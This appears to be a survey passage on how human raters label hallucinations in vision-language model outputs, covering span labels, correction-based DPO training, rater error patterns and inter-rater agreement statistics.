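The weakness is that the dataset counts unmarked words as accurate, even though raters could skip a few words when a sentence had many parts. This does no harm when the skipped words are punctuation, connecting words or openings such as "The image features", as they sometimes were. But a false phrase that a rater overlooks gets the same label as a true phrase that the rater checked. A separate mark for "checked and true" would prevent this, but it would require more clicking.

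Raters also have to decide where an error begins and ends, and they can differ widely. In the answer about the black sheep, they marked anything from four short stretches to the whole answer. When the only labels were accurate and inaccurate, a reward model trained on human-marked segments classified segments correctly 83.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a model trained on whole sentences. But newly generated responses have no human-marked segments, so Gunjal and colleagues couldn't use the segment model to choose between them and used the sentence model instead.

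#### A DPO loss for single chunks

To train directly on the spans, Gunjal and colleagues cut each response into chunks and changed the DPO loss so that it needs no second response. For a chunk $y$, let $x$ stand for everything that comes before it: the image, the question and the earlier part of the response. The log-ratio is

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

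and the loss on the chunk is $-\log\sigma(\beta r)$ if it is a preferred chunk and $-\log\sigma(-\beta r)$ if it is a dispreferred one. Neutral chunks drop out. The model can process a response once and get the losses for all its chunks together.

Suppose the rater marks only "red" in "A red kettle sits on the stove". The frozen copy gives "red" a log-probability of −1 at that position, and after some training the model gives it −3, so $r = -3 - (-1) = -2$. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.5, the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$.

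The probability of "red" has dropped from 37% to 5%, and the other 32 percentage points have to go to other words, but the label doesn't determine whether "blue" or "green" gets more of them. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) criticise M-HalDetect because its raters identify errors without giving the correct answer.

The chunk loss fixes the problem in the white cat example, where ordinary DPO can make the true description less likely. Each preferred chunk has its own loss, which falls only if that chunk becomes more likely than it was in the frozen copy. But this also makes missed errors more harmful, because if an unmarked false phrase counts as accurate, the loss trains the model to make that phrase more likely.

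Someone must also decide how to treat classes that are neither right nor wrong. Gunjal and colleagues tried treating the "analysis" class as neutral and as dispreferred. InstructBLIP often ends its answers with a sentence of general commentary, and they suspect that penalising such sentences may have led the model to keep describing when it had no more true details to give.

### Corrections

RLHF-V goes a step further than marking by having raters rewrite the hallucinated segments and leave the rest of the response alone. Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 prompts, some from existing training data and some written by GPT-4, and used an open model called Muffin to generate the responses. Each rewrite gives a preference pair without further judgement, with the corrected text as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

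The corrected responses average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or one correction for every 24 words and about 3,700 across the set. Besides the errors about objects and attributes mentioned earlier, 20.3% of the corrections concerned positions, 16.5% numbers, 5.3% actions and 6.8% a mixed group. *RLHF-V* reports 1,400 samples, but *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700, perhaps because the set grew after *RLHF-V* came out.

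#### What a preference is made of

The case for corrections rests on a simple decomposition. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred response and an inferior one as

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the real preference, such as the chosen response giving the kettle's colour correctly. $Y_s$ is a spurious feature that happens to be more common in the chosen responses but that raters don't care about, such as a favourite word. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, such as "a kettle sits on the stove" versus "on the stove there is a kettle".

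Two responses written separately differ in the quality being judged, in random variation and in spurious features. A model trained on rankings therefore needs many pairs to learn, for example, that an object's colour mattered and the wording didn't. Random variation slows this learning, and a spurious difference can lead the model to learn the wrong thing. If a rater instead corrects a response by changing only "red" to "blue", most of the other differences disappear.

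Yu and colleagues claim that corrections completely exclude $Y_s$ and $Y_n$, which seems too strong. Invented objects are the largest group of errors, and the natural way to correct an invented bowl of lemons is to delete it. Deletions make the chosen response shorter than the rejected one, so over many pairs the model can learn to prefer shorter responses, a spurious pattern in their sense. The decomposition is also only conceptual, since nobody measured the size of each part.

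They also object that rankings are ambiguous. When two long responses each have merits and flaws, raters often can't agree on which is better, and even a clear preference may not reveal the right answer. In their example, choosing the better description of a photograph with a clock doesn't reveal what time the clock shows.

One study replaced its corrections with 2,200 rankings from LLaVA-RLHF and found that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as roughly ten times as many rankings. This large gap probably reflects a real advantage for corrections, but the two datasets also differed in their images, prompts, raters and the model that wrote the responses. A cleaner test would have raters both rank and correct the same responses.

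#### When the rater sees more than the model

To correct a claim, the rater has to find the right answer, and for some claims, such as the one about the full refrigerator, the picture doesn't contain it. The rater then has to delete or soften the sentence. Corrections also do little for omissions, because the rater fixes only what the response already mentions.

A subtler problem arises when the right answer is visible to the rater but not to the model. Sun and colleagues describe this problem in ordinary training on example answers. A person can read the name "Roly's Café" on a menu, but the model receives an image too blurred to show it. Training on the answer "Roly's Café" then teaches the model to guess names.

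An experiment in the appendix of *RLHF-V* gives similar evidence. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model with sharper image input. Their model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The result doesn't directly apply to small human corrections, because the training texts were complete descriptions by another model. But it suggests that a correction such as the exact time on a distant clock could do harm if the model can't see the hands. The same concern applies to the correct answers that raters wrote for *MM-RLHF*.

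#### Giving the corrected words more weight

Most words in a corrected pair are the same in both versions. Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, so a few corrected tokens make up a small part of the total. Yu and colleagues replace that sum with a weighted average:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in u} \log p(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|.$$

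Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$. The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and they set it to 5. The score $s(y)$ replaces $\log \pi(y \mid I,x)$ throughout the DPO loss, for both responses and both copies of the model. Dividing by $N$ prevents a response's length alone from determining its score.

If a response has 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens make up 4 of 64, or about 6%, of the ordinary sum. With a weight of 5, they count as 20 and $N$ is 80, so their share rises to 25%.

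That 25% applies to the score of one response, but the loss depends on the difference between the scores of two responses. Words before the first correction are the same in both versions and have the same context, so the model gives them the same probabilities. These probabilities cancel in ordinary DPO, and they cancel here too when both versions have the same $N$. The probabilities of unchanged words after the correction don't cancel exactly, because "sits on the stove" follows "a blue kettle" in one version and "a red kettle" in the other.

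So the weight is less necessary than the 6% suggests. As an invented example, suppose that after some training the corrected tokens contribute 5 to the gap and the later unchanged tokens contribute 1, with $N = 80$ for both versions and $\beta = 0.5$, as in the paper.

| | Ordinary DPO | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 + 1 = 6 | (5 × 5 + 1) / 80 = 0.325 |
| Share from corrected tokens | 83% | 96% |
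| Gap times β | 3 | 0.163 |
| Loss | 0.049 | 0.615 |

The corrected tokens already account for 83% of the gap in ordinary DPO, and the weight raises their share to 96%. Dividing by $N$ has a larger effect. Ordinary DPO will make only small further updates on this pair, while the weighted loss has barely moved from its starting value of 0.693 and will keep producing larger ones. Comparing the two losses at the same $\beta$ therefore tests both the change in emphasis and a change in how long training keeps updating on a pair.

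### Whose responses the raters see

Researchers also choose which model's answers the raters judge. For LLaVA-RLHF, M-HalDetect and RLHF-V, raters judged text from the model that the researchers later trained, or from an earlier stage of it, so the labels concern mistakes that this model makes. For *MM-RLHF*, raters judged answers from much larger models, and Zhang and colleagues then used the pairs to train smaller ones. The preferred answers are better when they come from stronger models, but those models' mistakes may not be the ones the smaller model needs to unlearn.

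Companies helped make several of these sets. Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells data labelling, and used the company's labelling tool. *MM-RLHF* (2025) came from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, universities and other firms. Many sets rely on labels from models, but Zhang and colleagues paid people to label *MM-RLHF* because the differences between good responses are often small and the models of the time missed them. They expected to cut the cost later by using their reward model alongside human raters.

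### Matching the form to the purpose

Some types of label can be converted into others, mostly in one direction. Comparing a corrected response with the original shows which words the rater changed, and this gives span labels for everything except pure omissions. Counting the marked errors in two responses, with whatever weights the project chooses, ranks them for accuracy. A rater can't turn a ranking back into spans or corrections without looking at the image or video again.

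This favours corrections or spans when the aim is to reduce false claims and the budget allows it. Rankings are still better for judging a response as a whole, particularly when the main concern is something the response left out. A rater who ranks two responses can also add one sentence naming the error that decided the ranking, which takes little extra work and would have exposed the mislabelled cat.

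| Purpose | Form | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve responses overall, including what they leave out | ranking | two or more responses and a rule that puts accuracy first | training also rewards the errors in the winner |
| Train a reward model that explains its scores | scores with written reasons | trained raters and several minutes per long question | levels overlap, and terse reasons teach little |
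| Catch questions that are broken or have no answer | scores with written reasons, plus an answer from the rater | raters with the knowledge to reject the question | the answer may rely on details the model can't see |
| Measure how much of a description is wrong, or train an error detector | marked spans | rules for boundaries and for unmarked text | an overlooked error counts as true |
| Remove particular false claims with few labels | corrections | raters who can find the right answer in the picture | deletions teach the model to write less |
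| Keep the data usable under other rules later | corrections, with undetermined claims marked separately | the most time per response | fewer responses for the same money |

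## How raters check a description against an image, and what they miss

Rankings, spans and corrections all depend on a rater comparing text with an image. If the rater overlooks a false claim, it usually enters the training data as a true one. Raters miss some errors far more often than others, partly because of how the labelling task presents the image and the text.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a model describes the boat in a harbour photograph as wooden. The rater first works out what would make this claim false, in this case a hull of some other material. The rater then finds the boat, zooms in until its surface is clear, and decides whether it matches the description.

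Each step can fail. A rater who reads quickly may take in "boat" but skip "wooden", and so stop searching after finding any boat. The rater may also check the wrong boat. Zooming helps only if the image file contains the detail. The comparison may require knowledge the rater lacks, such as how painted fibreglass differs from painted timber. A rater who can't tell may accept the claim because nothing contradicts it.

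| Kind of claim | How the check goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Small or partly hidden object | the rater doesn't find it, or mistakes a similar shape for it | the area at full resolution |
| Material | the surface looks plausible at a glance | a close view of texture and joins |
| Count in a crowd | the rater estimates, or counts someone twice | a mark on each person already counted |
| Left and right | the rater mixes up the viewer's left and the subject's left | a written rule on viewpoint |
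| Unreadable text | the rater sees the expected word in blurred letters | reading letter by letter, or "cannot be determined" |
| Absence | the rater stops searching too early | a search of the whole frame in strips |
| Specialist image | the rater can't recognise what the claim describes | a specialist |

This table is based mostly on reasoning about the task, because the available figures by type of claim come from tests of models. The model detectors that Saito and colleagues tested were weakest on direction and number. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two model judges agreed least on counts and on text in the image. People may well struggle with the same claims, but these results don't establish that.

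Oh and colleagues also asked people to check claims taken from image captions, first against the caption and then against the image. The raters didn't know which system had written a caption or what the model judges had decided. Of their 217 judgements about the image, 157 were "yes", 46 were "uncertain" and 9 were an explicit "no". The sample deliberately included claims about lighting, camera and style as well as objects, which may have raised the share of "uncertain" answers. Even so, if the form had allowed only "true" or "false", raters would have had to guess on the uncertain claims, and those guesses could easily have outnumbered the clear errors.

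It also helps to record why a claim is undecidable, because a sharper copy of the image may help when the original is too poor to use, but not when the image doesn't contain the answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) collected answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Raters could answer "Unsuitable Image" if the picture was too blurred or dark to use, or "Unanswerable" if the picture couldn't settle the question.

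### Obvious and elusive errors

In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch false statements about images. To build their dataset, HHVD, they had a vision-language model exhaustively describe images from AMBER, an existing hallucination test set. They told the model to include materials, exact colours, small lettering, counts and points of contact between objects. They also told it to make bold guesses and never answer "unclear", which encouraged errors.

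The volunteers saw short statements, each paired with its image. Every false statement contained exactly one word that didn't match the picture, and true statements were mixed in so that volunteers couldn't assume there was an error. AI experts checked all the pairs beforehand.

The researchers recruited 40 volunteers through social media, 29 men and 11 women aged 18 to 60, all native Chinese speakers. Volunteers had 15 seconds per item to pick out the wrong word, or leave the item blank if everything matched. If time ran out, the form recorded a missing response and moved on. Five people judged each pair independently, and the researchers report 4,470 responses, or about 112 per volunteer.

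| Volunteers who found the wrong word | Median response time | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | any | obvious |
| 3 of 5 | over 12 seconds | elusive |
| 3 of 5 | 12 seconds or less | neutral |
| 0 to 2 of 5 | any | elusive |

The final dataset has 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive errors and 689 true statements. Elusive errors make up 38% of the false statements, but the share would be lower if the dataset included the neutral ones. Five judgements on each of the 1,259 statements would take 6,295 responses, but there were 4,470, enough for only 894 statements. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps some of the true statements never went to volunteers.

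One image of a boat illustrates both categories. All five volunteers caught the false claim that the scene was cloudless, but only one (20%) caught the false claim that the boat was wooden. The median response time for the second claim was 2.3 seconds, so at least three of the five answered with more than 12 seconds left, and a longer time limit alone would probably not have helped them. Another example the researchers treat as elusive is the claim that a black knit cap is a black beret.

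According to Pang and colleagues, obvious errors involve invented objects or clear mismatches, while elusive ones involve materials, subtle attributes and relations within a small area. They don't report counts by type, so it isn't clear whether people miss errors about materials more often than, say, errors about left and right.

Five judgements per statement also make the categories rough. Suppose each volunteer has a 60% chance of catching a particular error. The chance that at least four of the five catch it is

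$$5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.34,$$

and the chance that at most two catch it is about 0.32. The same error could easily end up in either category.

#### How far the result carries over to paid raters

The volunteers were not trained raters and had 15 seconds per statement, while the raters for MM-RLHF spent several minutes on a long-answer question. Trained raters with more time would probably miss fewer of these errors.

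Other features of the experiment made the task easier than real labelling. Each statement was short and had at most one wrong word, while a full response has many more words to check and can contain several errors. Errors were also common, appearing in 45% of the final dataset. Saito and colleagues found errors in about one in fifteen of GPT-5's sentences, and a rater who rarely meets an error may search less carefully.

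The mix of errors is also unusual, because a model that has to guess at materials and brands will probably make more mistakes about them than it would in ordinary use. The categories are based only on how often volunteers found the wrong word, not on how often they objected to a true statement, so an overly suspicious group would make many errors look obvious.

#### Whether models share the distinction

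Pang and colleagues then looked for the same distinction inside three open models. They took the difference between each model's average internal activations on false statements and on true ones, once for obvious errors and once for elusive ones, which gave two directions in the model's vector space. They removed one direction at a time while the model judged new statements as consistent with the image, inconsistent or uncertain.

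Both interventions reduced wrong verdicts. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the "obvious" direction lowered the probability of a wrong verdict on obvious errors by 32 percentage points, but 26 of those points went to "uncertain" and only 6 to the correct verdict.

The researchers conclude that each direction works best on its own type of error. But at the settings they selected, the "obvious" direction did better on both types in two of the three models, and the "elusive" direction did better on both in the third. The categories describe what people notice, and it isn't clear that they correspond to two separate kinds of error inside a model.

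### Reading before looking

A rater who reads "wooden boat" before looking at the picture expects to see wood. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence on whether such expectations change verdicts, from a related task in veterinary medicine. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI tool's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded their own verdicts first, then saw the tool's findings and could revise.

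When the tool flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start accepted it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had looked at the image first. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07), although it passes the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. The tool flagged only findings with at least 60% confidence, which allows a sharper comparison at that cut-off. Acceptance jumped there by 24 percentage points when the flag was visible from the start, and by 11 points when radiologists had looked at the image first.

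Radiologists who looked first were no more accurate overall (90% against 91% for the other group). The tool alone reached 94%, so relying on it was often sensible. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, those who looked first did slightly better when the tool was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With 19 participants, these gaps are too small to be conclusive.

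A clinic with an accurate tool may have little reason to change the order. A labelling project has a stronger reason, because it pays raters to notice when the text is wrong. The extra step seems to add little time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, the radiologists who looked first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 verdicts, so mistakes from a careless first look could go uncorrected.

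Raters also need to look at the image again after reading the description. Few people who see a photograph of a harbour will think about what a boat's hull is made of until they read a claim about it. The rater instructions in *PoSh* (2025), a project on evaluating detailed image descriptions, include a look before reading and a check afterwards. Raters look at the image, read a correct reference description, read the generated one, and then reread the generated one while marking the smallest wrong spans. The reference helps them find errors and omissions, but it could also lead them to reject a true detail that it leaves out.

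### Long descriptions and long sessions

There is little evidence on how description length and rater fatigue affect error detection. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) point out that one wrong number is hard to notice in a long description that is otherwise correct, but they didn't test how detection changes with length. The HHVD experiment can't be used to measure either effect, because its 112 statements are short and take at most 28 minutes in total.

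Some projects guard against fatigue. Fogliato and colleagues split their 40 images into two sessions to reduce the load. Saito and colleagues, whose trusted raters each labelled between 1,000 and 2,000 images, checked quality after every batch of about 200 and sent poor batches back. These checks can catch a tired rater, but they don't show when the rater became tired or whether long descriptions were the cause.

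Raters' attention matters most after a description's first sentence, and finding that sentence accurate gives them little reason to trust the rest. Saito and colleagues found that errors in model-written descriptions were rarer in the first sentence and most frequent in the second to fourth. They suggest that the first sentence often summarises the whole scene, while the next ones add details.

### Judging without the picture

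A description can seem plausible to someone who has to judge it by its text, even when it contains errors. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated answers that GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts had written about photographs. Sighted raters who had the image gave Gemini's answers significantly lower marks for correctness and said they contained wrong information. Blind and low-vision raters, who had to rely on the text, found the answers from all three sources highly plausible, at 0.84 out of 1 on average.

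The two groups answered slightly different questions, because only people who could see the image could judge correctness directly. In interviews, blind and low-vision raters said that detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressed uncertainty lowered their trust, even though the uncertainty often came from a poor photograph. A sighted rater who reads the answer without checking the image is in a similar position, and may well favour detail and distrust uncertainty too.

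People who can't see the image can check a description, but not reliably. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026) found errors most easily when they already knew the subject. Those in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed their own camera position or lighting for a model's mistakes. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind participants used a program to identify food packages and noticed only half of its errors, even with repeated attempts.

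Comparing several descriptions helps people spot unreliable claims. Chen, Iyer and Pavel showed 15 blind or low-vision people either one description of an image, a list of nine from three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and differed. Participants flagged 0.53 claims per image as unreliable with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. Most of the additional flags were justified. Of the 118 claims flagged with the summary, 91 were wrong or speculative, 13 were false alarms, and most of the rest were opinions.

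Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so part of the increase comes from having more to find. Participants also relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between descriptions, which can't reveal an error that all the models share. Touch is another way to check an image. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier work in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch in layers instead of reading a caption.

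When collecting preference labels, it makes sense to judge accuracy and usefulness separately. Sighted raters can check which claims are true against the image, and blind users can say which of the true details they need.

### Specialist images

A rater without medical training can see an X-ray but may be unable to judge a claim about it. Specialists can judge the claim, but they sometimes disagree with each other. Fogliato and colleagues used images that had each been labelled by 10 to 13 radiologists, whose agreement was weak. The researchers had favoured difficult images, but the result still suggests that one specialist's verdict shouldn't settle a difficult case.

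Looking at the evidence does not guarantee a particular verdict. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) grouped radiologists by how often they opened an AI system's evidence for a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The group that opened it least often (8% of the time) and the group that opened it most often (45%) both agreed with about 81% of the system's positive findings. A group in between, which opened it 26% of the time, agreed with 91%. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and the groups may have differed in other ways. They are a reason not to treat a rater's click or drawn box as proof that the rater understood the image.

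### A checking procedure

Some of the steps below come from commercial practice. The labelling firm Turing says in *Evaluating 50,000+ Multimodal AI Responses Across Image-Grounded Reasoning Tasks* that its raters excluded prompts answerable without the image and checked facts before choosing a preference. It says they could use reverse image search, outside sources and the image's filename. This is the firm's own account and includes no measured error rates.

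Raters can look up a landmark's name to check it, but a filename may be wrong, and the model may never have received it. Turing also says that a descriptive response counted as factually correct if it had less than 20% as many wrong observations as correct ones. A description with ten true observations and one invented object would pass. That threshold may be reasonable for a general quality rating, but a project to reduce hallucination needs a record of the invented object.

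| Step | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen out prompts answerable without the image | raters judge general knowledge instead of the picture | practised, according to Turing |
| 2. Show the image at full resolution, with zoom | small objects, materials and lettering | zoom practised by Fogliato and colleagues |
| 3. Look at the image and note the main contents before reading | the text sets expectations | tested on X-rays with AI findings; *PoSh* has raters look first |
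| 4. Go claim by claim, and look again for each one | skipped words and long descriptions | claim-by-claim checks practised by Oh and colleagues |
| 5. Require a region for each verdict, or the area searched for an absence claim | quick acceptance and confusion between similar objects | appears in annotation instructions; benefit for human raters untested |
| 6. Allow lookup, and record what the rater used | unfamiliar places, products and signs | lookup practised, according to Turing |
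| 7. Allow "cannot be determined", with a reason | guessing | practised in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* |
| 8. Send specialist images to specialists | missing knowledge | practised by Fogliato and colleagues |
| 9. Let one objection reopen an item | errors that most raters miss | similar rule practised by Saito and colleagues |

Only step 3 has support from a controlled comparison, and that comparison used a different task. Researchers could easily run a direct test by planting known errors in descriptions, randomly assigning raters to look at the image first or read the description first, and counting both missed errors and false alarms.

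Step 9 is necessary because a majority vote can hide the errors that are hardest to see. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of catching the false claim about the wooden boat, as the HHVD result suggests. If three raters work independently, the chance that at least two catch it is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 \approx 0.10,$$

while the chance that at least one catches it is $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$. A majority vote would therefore accept the false claim about 90% of the time, whereas a single-objection rule would send it for review about half the time. The 20% comes from only five hurried volunteers, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them.

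The single-objection rule also produces more false alarms to review. Saito and colleagues used a slightly stricter version, reviewing a sentence by hand if one trusted rater or any two raters had called it incorrect.

Applying all nine steps to every claim would be expensive. A project with a limited budget could require regions and repeat checks mainly for claims about materials, fine attributes and local relations, which Pang and colleagues associate with elusive errors. A quick look is probably enough for a claim such as "there is a boat" when the boat fills half the frame.

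## Measuring agreement and auditing the labels

The usual evidence that raters checked carefully is agreement between them. Two or more raters label the same items independently, and the project reports how often their verdicts match. Agreement can be calculated in several ways, and the choice of method can make the same labels look excellent or poor.

### One set of labels, three figures

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 claims about images.

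| | B says supported | B says unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says supported | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A says unsupported | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims with matching verdicts, here $p_o = 0.92$.

Much of this would happen by chance. Each rater accepts 94% of the claims, so if both gave out verdicts at random at that rate, they would both accept a claim 88.4% of the time and both reject it 0.4% of the time. The expected agreement $p_e$ is therefore 0.887. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

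$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29.$$

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters, and alpha also works when some labels are missing. For this table, alpha is also 0.29.

The free-marginal version ignores the raters' habits and assumes that chance would spread verdicts evenly over the $k$ possible labels, so $p_e = 1/k$. With two labels this gives

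$$\kappa_{\text{free}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.84.$$

If each rater had rejected six claims at random, the two would still have agreed on about 89% of the claims. Kappa would be about 0, but the free-marginal value would be 0.77. If the raters had instead both accepted 46 claims, both rejected 46 and disagreed on 8, raw agreement would still be 92% and the free-marginal value 0.84, but kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.84. Kappa is low in the original table because rejections are rare and the raters seldom agree on them.

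| Figure | Value | What a buyer of labels can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | how many verdicts would probably stay the same if the other rater had done the work |
| Kappa | 0.29 | the raters do only modestly better than chance, given how seldom they reject a claim |
| Free-marginal value | 0.84 | the same as raw agreement, on a scale where tossing a coin scores 0 |
| Agreement on rejections | 33% | when one rater rejects a claim, how often the other does too (2 of 6) |

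For a buyer who wants to reduce hallucination, the last row matters most, because the model is supposed to learn from the rejected claims. A seller who quotes only 92% or 0.84 has given no information about that row. The simplest solution is for the buyer to ask for the full table of verdicts and calculate all four from it.

Marked spans need another measure, since two raters can find the same error and mark different words. The IoU formula for boxes also works for text. It divides the number of characters both raters marked by the number that at least one marked. In the French answer about the black sheep, the three raters marked 90, 111 and 168 characters. The first two raters' marks share 74 characters and together cover 127, so their IoU is 0.58. The other two pairs score 0.54 and 0.66, and the average is 0.59. A project also has to decide how to score items that neither rater marked,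 because counting them as perfect agreement can raise the average considerably when most responses contain no error.

### Published measurements

Agreement seems to drop when raters have to judge more than text. In *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), ten raters compared 100 pairs of responses for each of eight tasks. They agreed 73.2% of the time on text questions, 62.5% on questions about images and 62.1% on questions about videos. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. With two options and no ties, 62.5% agreement corresponds to a free-marginal kappa of 0.25.

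The researchers also measured how written feedback affected agreement. The feedback consists of a critique, which assesses a response's strengths and weaknesses against detailed criteria, and a refinement, which suggests improvements. Agreement rose to 70.5% on image questions and 67.2% on video questions, and rose less on text, to 74.1%. With 100 pairs per task, a five-point gain on any one task could be luck, but agreement rose on all eight tasks, so the effect is probably real.

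The cause of the higher agreement is less clear. Writing a critique may make raters look more closely at the picture. Raters who read someone else's critique could also agree more because they adopt its verdict, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence of accuracy. In the full dataset, the feedback came from both human raters and commercial models.

In SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues made a larger measurement, collecting 20,000 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models produced 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 contain deliberate errors. People wrote 400, and the researchers machine-translated each into the other three languages, correcting the translations where necessary. Twelve raters per language, mostly European university students, each labelled about 1,250 items over a month for roughly €15 an hour. Three raters independently marked each response.

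Raters judged whether each response contained any hallucination. Their free-marginal alpha was 0.41 for randomly drawn model responses (about 71% raw agreement), 0.46 for model responses that a model judge had preselected to balance the types of error (73%), and 0.57 for human-written responses (79%). Mickus and colleagues chose the free-marginal version because the three groups have different error rates, which would have affected the ordinary coefficient. This makes the groups easier to compare, but makes it harder to see how well the raters agreed on the errors themselves.

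For the preselected responses, span IoU was 0.42 when any error label counted as a match and 0.31 when the raters also had to choose the same type of error. The marks on the black sheep answer therefore overlap more than usual, even though they look so different. Presence agreement on the model responses varied by language, from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese. Each language had its own raters, so the lower French agreement could be due to the raters or the responses.

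MHaluBench has by far the highest figure, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.822, but its raters had an easier task. Chen and colleagues gave three people with graduate-level qualifications claims that ChatGPT had already separated, and the raters chose between two verdicts for each. SHEEP's raters had to find the errors in whole responses. MHaluBench's published detector scores also imply that about 55% of the claims in responses about images were false, so a shortage of false claims didn't lower kappa as it does in the worked example. The 0.822 also covers a second task, in which raters checked generated images against their text prompts.

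| Source | What raters decided | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, image questions | which response is better | raw agreement | 62.5%, or 70.5% with written feedback |
| Ji and colleagues, video questions | which response is better | raw agreement | 62.1%, or 67.2% with written feedback |
| Mickus and colleagues, random model responses | whether the response contains a hallucination | free-marginal alpha | 0.41 |
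| Mickus and colleagues, human-written responses | whether the response contains a hallucination | free-marginal alpha | 0.57 |
| Mickus and colleagues, preselected responses | which characters are wrong | span IoU | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Chen and colleagues | whether a given claim is hallucinatory | Fleiss's kappa | 0.822 |

Converting these results to one coefficient wouldn't make them comparable, because the raters answered different questions. Ji and colleagues' criteria include how informative a response is, for example, while SHEEP's raters judged only whether it was correct.

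### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless raters. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They identify five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. The resulting labels can look alike, but the sources often call for different changes to the labelling process. Applied to claims about pictures, they might look like this:

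| Source | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | the rater doesn't notice that the "red" kettle is blue | recheck the item and retrain the rater |
| Ambiguity | "to the left of the armchair", with no stated viewpoint | a written rule |
| Impossibility | a closed refrigerator described as full | a "cannot be determined" verdict |
| Subjectivity | a kitchen with a relaxed mood | a separate class, or a record of all the verdicts |
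| Annotator's identity | a regional dish that only some raters recognise | raters with the relevant knowledge |

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters agree more when they judge a statement against a photograph than against its caption, which contains less detail. Five raters decided whether a photograph's caption supported each of 225 short statements, contradicted it or left it open, and then judged the same statements against the photograph itself. They were unanimous on 105 statements with the caption and on 92 with the photograph. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 statements and increased it on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers chose statements that earlier raters had labelled as left open by the caption, so ordinary claims probably cause less disagreement.

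The raters' confidence was only slightly lower when they disagreed. With photographs, it averaged 5.41 out of 6 on statements where they were unanimous and 4.76 on those where they split three to two. A project therefore can't rely on raters to flag ambiguous items, because those on both sides may be fairly confident.

Written reasons were more useful because they revealed changes that the verdicts alone would have hidden. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one rater explained their verdict on the same statement twice, first with the caption and then with the photograph. In 157 pairs, the rater kept the same verdict but gave a different reason.

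Agreement also depends on the question, even when the material stays the same. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used human labels for 300 posts that TikTok had removed. Alpha was 0.81 on whether a post was political, 0.48 on whether it was intolerant and 0.38 on whether it encouraged reflection or civic engagement. For questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, a threshold Krippendorff suggested, the researchers took the majority verdict as the answer. For the others, they kept the share of raters who gave each verdict.

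This rule is practical but rough. A clear question can still have a few ambiguous videos, and raters also make plain mistakes on unclear questions. To sort individual disputes, auditors need each rater's reasons and the regions they relied on. If one rater withdraws a verdict after seeing the region the other used, the disagreement was an error. If both looked at the same lamp from different viewpoints, the labelling rule is incomplete. If they agree on everything visible and still differ, it makes more sense to keep both verdicts than to let a third person break the tie.

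### Agreement on the wrong answer

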